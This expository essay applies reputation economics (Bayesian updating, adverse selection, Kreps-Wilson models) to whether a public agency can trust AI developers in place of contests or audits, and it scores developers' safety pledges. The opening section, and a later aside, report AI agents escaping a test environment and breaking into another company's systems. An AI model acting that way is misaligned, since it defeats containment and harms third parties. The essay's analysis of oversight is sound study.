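# Reputation as a substitute for contests or independent verification of AI developers

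## Three ways to decide whether to rely on an AI developer

Companies that build advanced AI systems know far more about those systems than buyers or regulators do. An outsider deciding whether to rely on such a company can look at its past conduct, make it compete against rivals, or have someone independent check its claims. Competition and checking take money and time, and checking also requires the company to disclose things it would rather keep private. A record of past conduct already exists and takes little money or time to read. Outsiders would therefore benefit from knowing when a good record is enough by itself. Economists studied versions of this problem for decades before AI companies existed.

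Suppose a public agency runs the software that forecasts demand, balances supply and switches lines in and out on an electricity grid. It wants AI agents to maintain that software by finding faults, writing repairs and installing them. These agents are programs built on an AI model that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Two companies could supply them. Developer A has sold similar agents to hospitals and water utilities for years, and people in the trade think well of it. Developer B is newer, and few people know much about it. Both companies promise that their agents will stay within the permissions the agency gives them, and that the company will report any breach within a day.

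That promise matters in practice. In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists this episode among the events behind recent calls for better outside oversight.

### What each instrument yields and what it costs

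The agency's least demanding option is to rely on reputation, the probability it assigns to a developer being trustworthy, based on the developer's past conduct. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, a survey of the economics, use the word for buyers' beliefs about a seller's skill and behaviour. Those beliefs draw on direct experience of the seller, experience with other sellers, reports from third parties, and things the seller does outside the deal. For Developer A, the agency can ring the hospitals, read old incident reports, and check what came of the promises A made three years ago. This takes perhaps two weeks of staff time and requires no one to disclose secrets. However, the record covers only the work A was doing at the time. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis tell researchers to ask "reputation for what", and A's record on a hospital's booking system may be a poor guide to its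 work on a grid. Developer B has hardly any record, good or bad.

In a contest, several candidates compete openly and the buyer chooses between them by comparing bids, tests or results. The agency could give both developers a copy of its software with a hundred planted faults, let their agents work on it for a month, and count the repairs, the new faults, and any attempts to reach systems that were off limits. It would learn how A and B do on this particular job under the same conditions, which no record contains. But it has to build the copy, write the rules, staff the judging and wait, while the old software keeps ageing. Both developers pay to take part and only one wins the contract, so a firm that expects to lose may not enter. The agency also gives up some secrecy, because the loser learns how the grid's software works.

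Independent verification is a check of a developer's claims or conduct by someone the developer does not control. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and "evaluation" for measuring what a system or a company is like. They grade audits into four levels of assurance, which give a fair idea of what a check costs in time:

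| Level | How long it takes | What the auditors get |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outside access to several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents |
| Moderate | Months at least | Deeper access, internal logs, staff interviews, repeats of some of the company's own tests |
| High | Years | Full access to all models and authority to examine any area of concern |
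| Very high | Continuous | Enough understanding of systems, hardware and governance to detect active deception |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that only the limited level was current practice, and they judged the top two not yet feasible. Their most important point for a buyer is that audits at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. The agency can therefore buy some reassurance fairly cheaply if it worries that Developer A is sloppy, but it may find nobody able to sell it the check it needs if it worries that Developer A lies. Developers also keep changing models, filters and the tools their agents can use, so an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and the agency would have to pay for ongoing audits rather than a single one.

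Secrecy is another obstacle to verification. Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, and they resist deep access because it exposes trade secrets and private data. Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure how much deep access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large its own network was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access did in estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently. But access to the internals was decisive in catching manipulation, where the developer sometimes passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another.

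The fairness result suggests that a secretive developer can sometimes offer more queries in place of its secrets. The manipulation result is less reassuring, because a dishonest developer would swap answers, and in that case the auditor needs what the developer least wants to show. Both experiments used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the results shouldn't be used to estimate how many extra queries would make up for secrecy about the agents that would run a grid.

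### Choosing a developer and believing one

A contest and a check produce different information. Suppose Developer A repairs 91 of the planted faults and Developer B repairs 84. The agency now knows that A did better, but it does not know whether 91 is good enough for a grid or whether A will admit a breach within a day. If both developers are careless, the contest picks the less careless one. A check may not show how developers compare. An auditor might confirm that A's agents stay inside their permissions, but the agency still would not know whether B's agents would have done the same job better for half the price.

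The agency makes two decisions that people often confuse. It selects a developer once, or once every few years, but it decides whether to rely on that developer's claims every time it receives one, such as that last night's update is safe, that there were no breaches this quarter, or that the new model behaves like the old one. Developer A could be the best firm on the market and still need monitoring. Developer B could report honestly that its agents break something one week in five, in which case the agency should believe the report and hire someone else. A contest mostly helps with selection and a check mostly helps with reliance, though buyers can combine them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into procurement, which would make passing a check a condition of entering the contest.

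*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which Miles Brundage and many co-authors wrote after a workshop in April 2019, makes an early and thorough case for checking AI developers when deciding whether to rely on them. By then, over 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether anyone followed them. As a remedy, the paper proposed verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements that people can assess with evidence and arguments. It compared the situation with flying, where passengers rely on the laws, norms, technologies and institutions that surround the manufacturer, rather than on its advertised concern for safety.

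Its argument concerned competition between developers as well as customer protection. If nobody can verify safety claims, a developer that cuts corners can gain an edge over one that doesn't, and developers have reason to fear that their rivals are cutting corners.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledges three limits of verification in its conclusion. Narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but people usually care more about the general ones. A verifiable claim may go unchecked because no customer asks. And if a check does expose a false claim, the people it harmed may lack the power to get anything changed. The first limit matters most for the grid. An auditor can check the claim "our agents stayed inside their permissions last month" against the logs, but the agency still has to rely largely on Developer A's record to judge whether it takes safety seriously when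 nobody is looking.

### Honesty, competence and incentives

The record would have to show that a developer is trustworthy, which covers several things. The 2020 report cites a well-known scheme by Mayer and colleagues that bases trustworthiness on benevolence, integrity and ability. The report treats integrity as having enough transparency and the right incentives to follow through. For the agency's purposes, a slightly different split works better. Honesty is whether a developer says what it believes to be true, competence is whether it can do what it says, and incentives determine whether it will benefit from continuing to do so.

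These often do not occur together. Developer B might sincerely but wrongly assure the agency that its agents respect their permissions, having never tested this properly. Developer A might be honest and able but three weeks from missing a deadline that decides its next round of funding.

Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, makes a related distinction between reputation and trust. "Reputation" is the belief that someone *is* something, which people revise as evidence comes in. "Trust" is the expectation that someone will *do* something, which rests on repeated dealings and the prospect of punishment. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis use "reputation" for both, and the definition above also covers both. The difference matters because evidence that A was careful last year supports a belief about what A is, but whether A will be careful next year also depends on what A stands to lose.

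### The economists' vocabulary

Economists call the hidden, lasting trait of an actor its type: careful or careless, honest or opportunist. The agency cannot see a developer's type, so it works with a probability. The probability it holds before the next piece of evidence arrives is its prior, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of that evidence if the developer is careful ÷ chance of it if the developer is careless)

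Say the agency puts the odds that Developer A is careful at 4 to 1, which is 80%. It then learns that A once found a fault in its own agents and told its customers before anyone else noticed. Suppose a careful developer would do that in 60% of such cases and a careless one in 20%. A careful developer is then three times as likely to do it, so the odds triple to 12 to 1, or about 92%. If the agency had heard the same story about Developer B, starting from even odds, it would have ended at 3 to 1, or 75%.

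Now suppose A also publishes a polished safety policy. If careless developers are just as likely as careful ones to publish one, the ratio is 1 and the agency should not change its estimate. A signal is an observable act or fact that carries information about a hidden type, and it is more informative the further this ratio is from 1. Acts that a careless developer would find hard to imitate are therefore better signals than polished documents.

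When buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones, they face adverse selection, a problem George Akerlof described in 1970. Suppose careful maintenance is worth 100 to the agency and careless maintenance is worth 40. If half the developers are careless and the agency can't tell which, it will pay at most 70, the average value. A careful developer whose costs are 80 will turn down the work, but a careless one whose costs are 20 will accept it, so the agency loses the developers it wanted. Brundage and colleagues expect something similar in AI, because responsible developers bear the cost of safety work while less cautious ones can make much the same claims for less.

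Moral hazard concerns hidden conduct. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis illustrate how it differs from adverse selection with a firm of consultants. The client may not know how skilled the consultants are (adverse selection), or may know their skill but be unable to see whether they are working hard (moral hazard). The grid agency has both problems. It can learn a good deal from a contest in March about how able Developer A's engineers are, but not whether they will skip the tests in November.

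The last term is equilibrium, a situation in which each party is making its best response to what the others do, so nobody gains by changing course alone. In Cabral's simplest example, a seller can make a working product through effort that costs *e*, where *e* is less than 1. The product is worth 1 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and the buyer has to pay before finding out. Once paid, the seller does better by saving *e*. The buyer expects this and offers nothing. Both would prefer a deal with real effort at any price between *e* and 1, but they can't reach one if they meet only once. Much of the theory of reputation studies what changes when they expect to meet again.

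### When one instrument can replace another

The question is when the agency can let A's reputation stand in for a contest or a check. It can do so when the expected gain from using the other instrument is smaller than its cost, counting money, delay and lost secrecy together. The gain is how much better off the agency expects to be, on average, for having used it. Learning something is not enough. If the agency would hire A on the same terms whatever the contest showed, the contest gains it nothing as a way of choosing, however interesting the scores. For a check on A's promise about permissions, the gain is roughly

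chance that the promise is false × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided by catching it

Suppose for simplicity that careful developers keep this promise and careless ones break it. At the earlier odds of 12 to 1 that A is careful, the chance that its promise is false is 1 in 13. If the check catches a false promise half the time, and relying on one would cost the agency 100 million, the check is worth about 3.8 million. If the full cost of the check is 6 million, the agency can rely on A's reputation instead. For developer B, the odds are 3 to 1, so the same check is worth 12.5 million and the agency should pay for it. The value of a contest is the chance that B turns out to be the better choice multiplied by how much better it would be.

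These calculations assume that A's conduct doesn't depend on whether the agency checks. But if A learns that nobody will check, it has less reason to keep the promise, a problem known as moral hazard. The figure of 1 in 13 came from years in which A may have expected somebody to check, so it may not apply once A knows that nobody will.

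## What a developer's record can and cannot show

The figure of 1 in 13 for a false promise by Developer A started from a guess that the odds of A being careful were 4 to 1. An agency that wants to rely on such a figure to skip a check should know where it comes from. The agency usually has a run of years in which nothing bad happened, or nothing that outsiders heard about, along with the developer's promises and some evidence of whether the developer kept them.

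### Turning clean years into a probability

Suppose careful developers have a serious incident in 2% of years and careless ones in 20%, and the agency initially considers a developer equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful developer has a 98% chance of a clean year and a careless one has an 80% chance, so each clean year multiplies the odds that the developer is careful by 0.98 ÷ 0.80, or 1.225. Five clean years multiply the odds by 1.225⁵, or about 2.76, which raises the probability that the developer is careful from 50% to about 73%.

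Five years without an incident is weaker evidence that a developer is careful than many people would expect, because a careless developer has roughly a one-in-three chance of having the same record.

Now suppose the developer has an incident in the sixth year. An incident is ten times as likely if the developer is careless, so the odds that it is careful fall to a tenth of what they were, and the probability drops to about 22%. It would take more than eleven further clean years to bring the probability back to where it was.

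| Record | Probability of "careful", starting from even odds | Starting from 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 80% |
| 5 clean years | 73% | 92% |
| 10 clean years | 88% | 97% |
| 5 clean years, then an incident | 22% | 52% |

The starting odds matter a lot when the record is short, and most AI developers have sold agents for only a few years. An agency that starts at 80% is more confident before reading any reports than an agency that starts at 50% is after reading five years of clean ones.

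The incident rates are also guesses. If careless developers have a serious incident in only 5% of years, five clean years raise the probability that a developer is careful from 50% to 54%. The calculation assumes that the developer stays the same and that each year is an independent test of it. If a company has changed its owners, engineers and product since 2023, the years before those changes are weaker evidence of how careful it is now.

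### Rare disasters

Some failures are so rare that even a good developer's long record contains almost no information about them. According to a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if something has gone right all *n* times, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*.

The rule follows from the chance of *n* successes in a row, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if each trial fails with probability *p*. This chance equals 0.05 when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the failure rate were any higher, a perfect record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

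Suppose Developer A's agents have installed 3,000 repairs for hospitals and water utilities, and none caused an outage. The upper bound on the outage rate is 3/3,000, or one outage per 1,000 repairs. If the grid needs ten repairs a day, or 3,650 a year, A's perfect record is compatible with three or four outages a year, which a hospital might tolerate but a grid operator probably couldn't.

A clean record is much weaker evidence about catastrophes. To put a 95% upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the agency would need about 30,000 years without one. Ten developers with five clean years each supply only 50, which gives an upper bound of 6% a year. By Bayes' rule, even if careless developers cause a catastrophe in 1 year out of 100 and careful ones in 1 out of 10,000, five clean years only raise the agency's confidence that a developer is careful from 50% to 51%.

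The best way around this is to count smaller failures that have the same causes. If the developers whose agents exceed their permissions in trivial ways are also the ones whose agents are most likely to black out a city, the agency can learn from the trivial cases, which happen often enough to count. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, write that traditional high-risk industries developed their safety practices gradually by learning from accidents. They doubt that AI companies can rely on the same process, since some of the possible harms are irreversible or global. Counting small failures lets the agency learn without waiting for a disaster, but only if the developer reports them.

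### How a clean record misleads

Outsiders call a year clean if they know of no incident. Suppose careful developers disclose everything and careless ones hide half of their incidents. Careless developers then have a visible incident in 10% of years instead of 20%, and five clean years raise the probability that a developer is careful to 60% instead of 73%. If careless developers hide nine incidents in ten, their public record looks the same as that of careful ones, and the agency should ignore clean years. If they hide even more, careful developers disclose more incidents than careless ones do, so a disclosed incident becomes evidence that a developer is careful, and an agency that favours developers with fewer disclosed incidents will pick the wrong company.

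Careless developers can also behave carefully for as long as it is easy, and they often have good reason to. If four of A's five years were so easy that any developer would have taken the same precautions, only the fifth is evidence about A, and the probability rises from 50% to 55%. When the agency rings the hospitals, it should therefore ask less about how many years A has gone without trouble and more about what A did when it was late or short of money, including whether it still ran the tests.

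Fame can also mislead, because people may wrongly take a developer's top-ranked models as a sign that it is careful as well as able. The public record makes this mistake easy because it contains far more about ability than about care. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what 16 AI companies had published about themselves. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only Google and Inflection had published enough to show that they gave their trust and safety teams real power.

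Finally, people can fake ratings. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a public system that lets clients rate AI agents on three blockchains and doesn't require ratings to come from real transactions. They found that faking or destroying an agent's reputation cost a median of about five US cents on one blockchain and less than half a cent on the other two. Depending on the blockchain, between 59% and 91% of reviewers showed signs of being coordinated fake accounts. When the researchers removed the suspect reviews, more than three quarters of the rated agents on two of the blockchains had no valid feedback left. A reference from a named hospital that A has actually served is much harder to forge, so the agency should give it more weight.

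### How well AI developers have kept their promises

Promises avoid some of these problems. If a company promises to do something by a certain date, outsiders can check whether it did, without waiting for a disaster. AI developers have made many such promises since 2023, and several groups have tried to score them.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed the following year. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting models from theft. Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for evidence on each indicator for each company. They accepted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, excluding press reports, leaks and outside analysis. Two researchers scored everything separately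 and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple bottom with 13%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, but only the lower figure fits its results for individual companies.)

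A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence, not that a company broke its word. The companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence, and a company that guards its model weights well may have good reasons to keep its methods secret. Some of the high scores are weak evidence too. The commitment to label AI-made images and audio averaged 92%, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there. The safest reading of OpenAI's 83% is that it had published suitable evidence for 25 of the 30 indicators.

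The next large set of promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later reached twenty. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out the thresholds at which it would treat risks as intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts that the signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

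Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a document, so publication records are some of the firmest evidence there is about developers' promises. The frameworks were due in February 2025, and that month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the signatories had fallen short. Eight of the twenty still had no framework in late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories.

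Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of the twelve companies that did publish them against 65 criteria, many of which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 54%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, but the assessors acknowledge that their own organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write its framework.

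These scores measure what a company has written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may overrate a developer that promises a lot and does little, and they cite xAI as an example. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A draft of the framework had also set specific limits on capability. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 with cyber abilities above those limits, and the final framework, published a month later, had no such limits.

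The broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which appeared in July. The Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, test results and the companies' answers to a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

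| Company | White House commitments (evidence to 2024) | Text of safety framework (2025) | AI Safety Index (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |

Averaging these columns would be a mistake. The White House scores depend entirely on what companies chose to publish about themselves, and the framework scores depend on a single document from each company. The Index draws on more, but ten of its 37 indicators still concern information sharing. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ on information sharing and a D+, the highest grade any company received, on existential safety, which covers how a company would keep control of far more capable systems.

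The choice of evidence can reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers conduct more widely, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. An agency choosing between the two companies would have to decide whether it cared more about how firmly a company commits itself or about its wider conduct.

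### When developers rewrite their promises

Scores like these can go out of date quickly because developers can change their promises. Anthropic's 34% score applies to a policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

Anthropic published the first version of this policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It was the first safety framework of its kind, and it used if-then rules. If a model became capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund, two researchers at the institute GovAI, Anthropic backed these rules with a promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't get the safeguards ready in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

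Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Telling whether a model had crossed a threshold had been much harder than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so much time that stronger models were out before the results came in. Governments had moved slowly on safety, and some of the safeguards the old policy pointed towards might be impossible for one company to build alone.

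Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a later revision, repeats this argument. Anthropic acknowledged that this scenario hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore split the old policy into measures it would take whatever its rivals did and recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone.

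Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals, which it describes as targets rather than hard commitments.

The critics were mostly angry about trust. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the matter closely believed that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund also viewed the rewrite negatively at first, but they came to see it more positively because they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They had never thought a pause likely. They also pointed out that a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same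 threshold without equivalent safeguards.

But few people read footnotes, and Anthropic's staff seem to have described the policy in stronger terms. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong defending the rewrite, concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that the company's employees had called the policy binding more than a dozen times.

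On a strict reading, Anthropic never broke its pledge, because it withdrew the pledge before it came due. That is little comfort to anyone who was relying on it, since the pledge only mattered when keeping it would hurt the company. It is harder to say what the agency should conclude about Anthropic's character. If the argument about rivals is sound, a careful company might well have done the same thing, so the agency should hardly change its estimate that Anthropic is careful. But it should rely a good deal less on published pledges to predict conduct, including Developer A's.

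This point applies more strongly because other companies made similar changes. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came near a danger threshold, and that some of them now made pausing depend on what competitors did. All four had also gradually reversed earlier bans on military use of their models between 2024 and 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

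A pledge that depends on competitors is less useful to a buyer, because to predict whether the developer will hold back, the agency must also predict what several other companies will do. The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Anthropic explained its change at length, but Stelling and colleagues found that other revisions had come without a clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

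Anthropic also publishes some evidence against itself. Its log of policy changes lists several ways in which it fell short of the first version (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic could have kept quiet about these lapses, so the disclosure counts in its favour. However, the company itself judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and the next version of the policy extended the time allowed between tests from three months to six.

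Its newer goals have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met a goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its own biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic set the goal and also decided that it had met it. Williams and Freund had warned that the company would be judging its own work, since the new policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

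Anthropic announced a partial pause on 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause. It said it had stopped the general release of new advanced models and put off the early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also said it would wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of costly delays. The company had gone public eleven days earlier, and investors might have been expected to want new products.

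Amodei announced these steps in his 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also wrote that Anthropic's track record supports its overall strategy, since it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In a reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agreed that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but said that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

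That last point makes the November pause hard to evaluate. Anthropic gave up sales to pause, so the pause should count for more than another published policy. But it came during a year in which AI models had broken into other companies' systems and the public was already worried. A careless company under that much pressure might also have paused for six weeks. The agency should give the pause more weight if it thinks Anthropic would have paused without that pressure.

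## When a developer has reason to protect its reputation

A developer willing to cut corners may still behave carefully for years because its customers would leave if they found out it hadn't. If the grid agency could count on this, it could worry less about why Anthropic paused in November, or about whether Developer A would be careful without that pressure. It would only need to know that A would lose more than it gained by cutting corners.

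A developer's temptation is what it gains now by cutting a corner or making a false claim. Its reputation value is the future gains it would lose if the misconduct became known. An opportunist is careful only when it benefits from being careful, while a committed developer is careful regardless. Much of the theory concerns opportunists dealing with people who can't be sure which type of developer they face.

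### Why trust can unravel from the last contract

The usual argument for relying on reputation is that a developer will behave well this quarter to get next quarter's contract. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) showed that this reasoning can fail completely when everyone knows which round will be the last.

In Selten's story, a chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local firm decides whether to open a rival shop. If the local firm stays out, the chain earns 5 and the firm earns 1 elsewhere. If it opens, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. A chain that deterred the first 17 firms and shared the last three towns would earn 91, compared with 40 for sharing all 20.

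But in town 20, the last one, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market. A price war in town 19 would not change that, so the chain has no reason to fight there either, and the rival in town 19 knows this. The same argument applies to every earlier town, so every rival enters and the chain never fights. Selten found the gap between this reasoning and plausible behaviour disturbing, and thought that explaining it would take a theory of limited rationality.

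The agency and Developer A can end up in the same position. Suppose the agency will offer A at most twenty quarterly contracts. A loses no future business by skipping tests in the twentieth quarter, so if A is an opportunist it will skip them, and an agency that knows this won't hire A for that quarter. In the nineteenth quarter, A then has no later contract to lose, so it would skip the tests then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter, which implies that the agency never hires A, although both would have preferred twenty careful quarters.

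### How a small doubt restores good conduct

The argument depends on everyone being certain that A is an opportunist. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) instead let the chain store's rivals believe there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, and this changed the result greatly. The same reasoning applies to a developer whose customers must decide whether to trust it.

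Suppose the agency gains 1 million in a quarter when A is careful and loses 1 million when A cuts corners. It will hire A only if it thinks the chance of careful work is at least 50%. Call this threshold *b*. A makes a profit whenever the agency hires it, and a larger one if it cuts corners. The agency finds out afterwards what A did.

With one contract left, an opportunist cuts corners, so the agency hires A only if it thinks the chance that A is committed is at least 50% (*b*).

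With two contracts left, an opportunist that cuts corners reveals itself and loses the last contract. If the agency already thinks A is at least 50% likely to be committed, an opportunist will be careful now and cut corners on the last contract. If the agency is more doubtful, an opportunist can't be certain to be careful. The agency would then learn nothing from careful work and would stay below 50%, so A would lose the last contract anyway and an opportunist would have no reason to be careful. An opportunist can't be certain to cut corners either, because careful work this quarter would then prove that A was committed, and an opportunist would gain by faking it.

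In equilibrium, the opportunist is therefore careful only some of the time, at the frequency that puts the agency's belief at exactly 50% after a careful quarter. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of a careful quarter is then the agency's prior divided by *b*. The agency needs that chance to be at least *b*, so it hires A if its prior is at least *b*², or 25%.

Repeating the argument for three contracts gives *b*³, and with *n* contracts left the rule is

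the agency hires A if the chance that A is committed is at least *bⁿ*

With *b* at 0.5 and ten contracts left, the required chance is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Kreps and Wilson note that if rivals see even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is a natural fighter, and more than ten towns remain, they all stay out, because an ordinary chain would certainly fight to protect its reputation.

The table shows Developer A over ten contracts. It starts from a 10% chance that the developer is committed and assumes that the agency has seen only careful work so far.

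| Contracts left | Agency's estimate that A is committed | Chance that an opportunist is careful | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 5 | 10% | 100% | Hires A |
| 4 | 10% | 78% | Hires A |
| 3 | 12.5% | 43% | Could go either way |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | Could go either way |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | Could go either way |

If developer A is an opportunist and performs perfectly for six quarters, the agency can rely on it during that time but learns nothing about its character, because a committed developer would have done exactly the same.

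The one-in-a-thousand figure also holds only if careless work does no more harm than careful work does good. On a power grid, careless work could do far more harm, and the agency would then demand a much higher chance that the work would be careful before hiring anyone.

| Harm from careless work compared with the gain from careful work | Chance of care the agency requires (*b*) | Chance of commitment needed with 10 contracts left | Contracts that must remain if the chance of commitment is 1% |
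|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.1% | 7 |
| 9 times as large | 90% | 35% | 44 |
| 99 times as large | 99% | 90% | 459 |

In the last row, reputation hardly helps over ten contracts, because the agency has to be 90% sure of A's character before it starts. The theory most strongly supports relying on reputation for work where mistakes do little harm, but the agency had less need of a contest or a check for that work anyway.

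### Where the doubt comes from

This argument depends heavily on outsiders seeing a small chance that a company will ignore its own interests. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), a companion paper to Kreps and Wilson's, gives several reasons why they reasonably might. A firm consists of many people with their own preferences and information, so its choices need not follow from a single calculation of profit. It may also have committed itself to a course of action in advance, or be playing a larger game that outsiders can't see. An AI developer, for example, might have a safety team with a veto, or a founder who would rather lose money than release something dangerous.

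Milgrom and Roberts also found that a reputation is worth more to a firm, and the firm will give up more to keep it, when the firm can use it more often and sooner. A developer with forty customers who talk to one another therefore has more reason to be careful than one with a single large customer, even if their revenues are the same. A developer that plans to leave the business next year has very little reason to be careful.

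Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that even less doubt can be enough. A reputation can survive even if every outsider knows the firm's true motives, as long as they aren't sure that the others know. Each hospital might be certain that A is an opportunist and still hire it, expecting A to behave well to protect its reputation with the others.

Kreps and Wilson concede that their model makes reputation fragile, since a single lapse proves the worst, and that reputation seems to be more powerful the more fragile it is. Customers who forgive a first offence therefore give up part of what kept the developer careful. This is a problem for the agency, which might have good reasons to forgive Developer A, such as the cost of moving to Developer B.

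The agency may also have a reputation to protect. It might want developers to believe that it always cancels a contract after a breach, while A wants to be known for never giving in to a customer. When both sides are unsure about each other and both want to look tough, Kreps and Wilson find that they play a game of chicken, in which each keeps taking losses in the hope that the other will give way first. Reputation can then make disputes longer and more expensive.

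In their last and most damaging caveat, they suspect that a theorist could get almost any behaviour out of such a model by choosing the right initial doubt. An opportunist copies whichever committed type people have in mind. If customers imagine that a principled company tests everything twice, A will do the same, but if they imagine one that never misses a delivery date, A will deliver on time and may skip tests to do it.

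### How long outsiders can stay doubtful

The threshold rule comes from one game with a fixed end. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a result that covers every equilibrium in many games. A developer's Stackelberg payoff is what it would earn if it could commit in advance to the conduct of its choice and everybody believed it. If outsiders assign any positive prior probability to the developer being a type that always acts this way, a patient enough developer earns nearly that much.

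Suppose outsiders initially think there is a 1% chance that A is committed to careful work, and they rely on A in a given round only if they think it is at least 90% likely to work carefully. Now suppose A works carefully in every round, whether or not it is committed to doing so.

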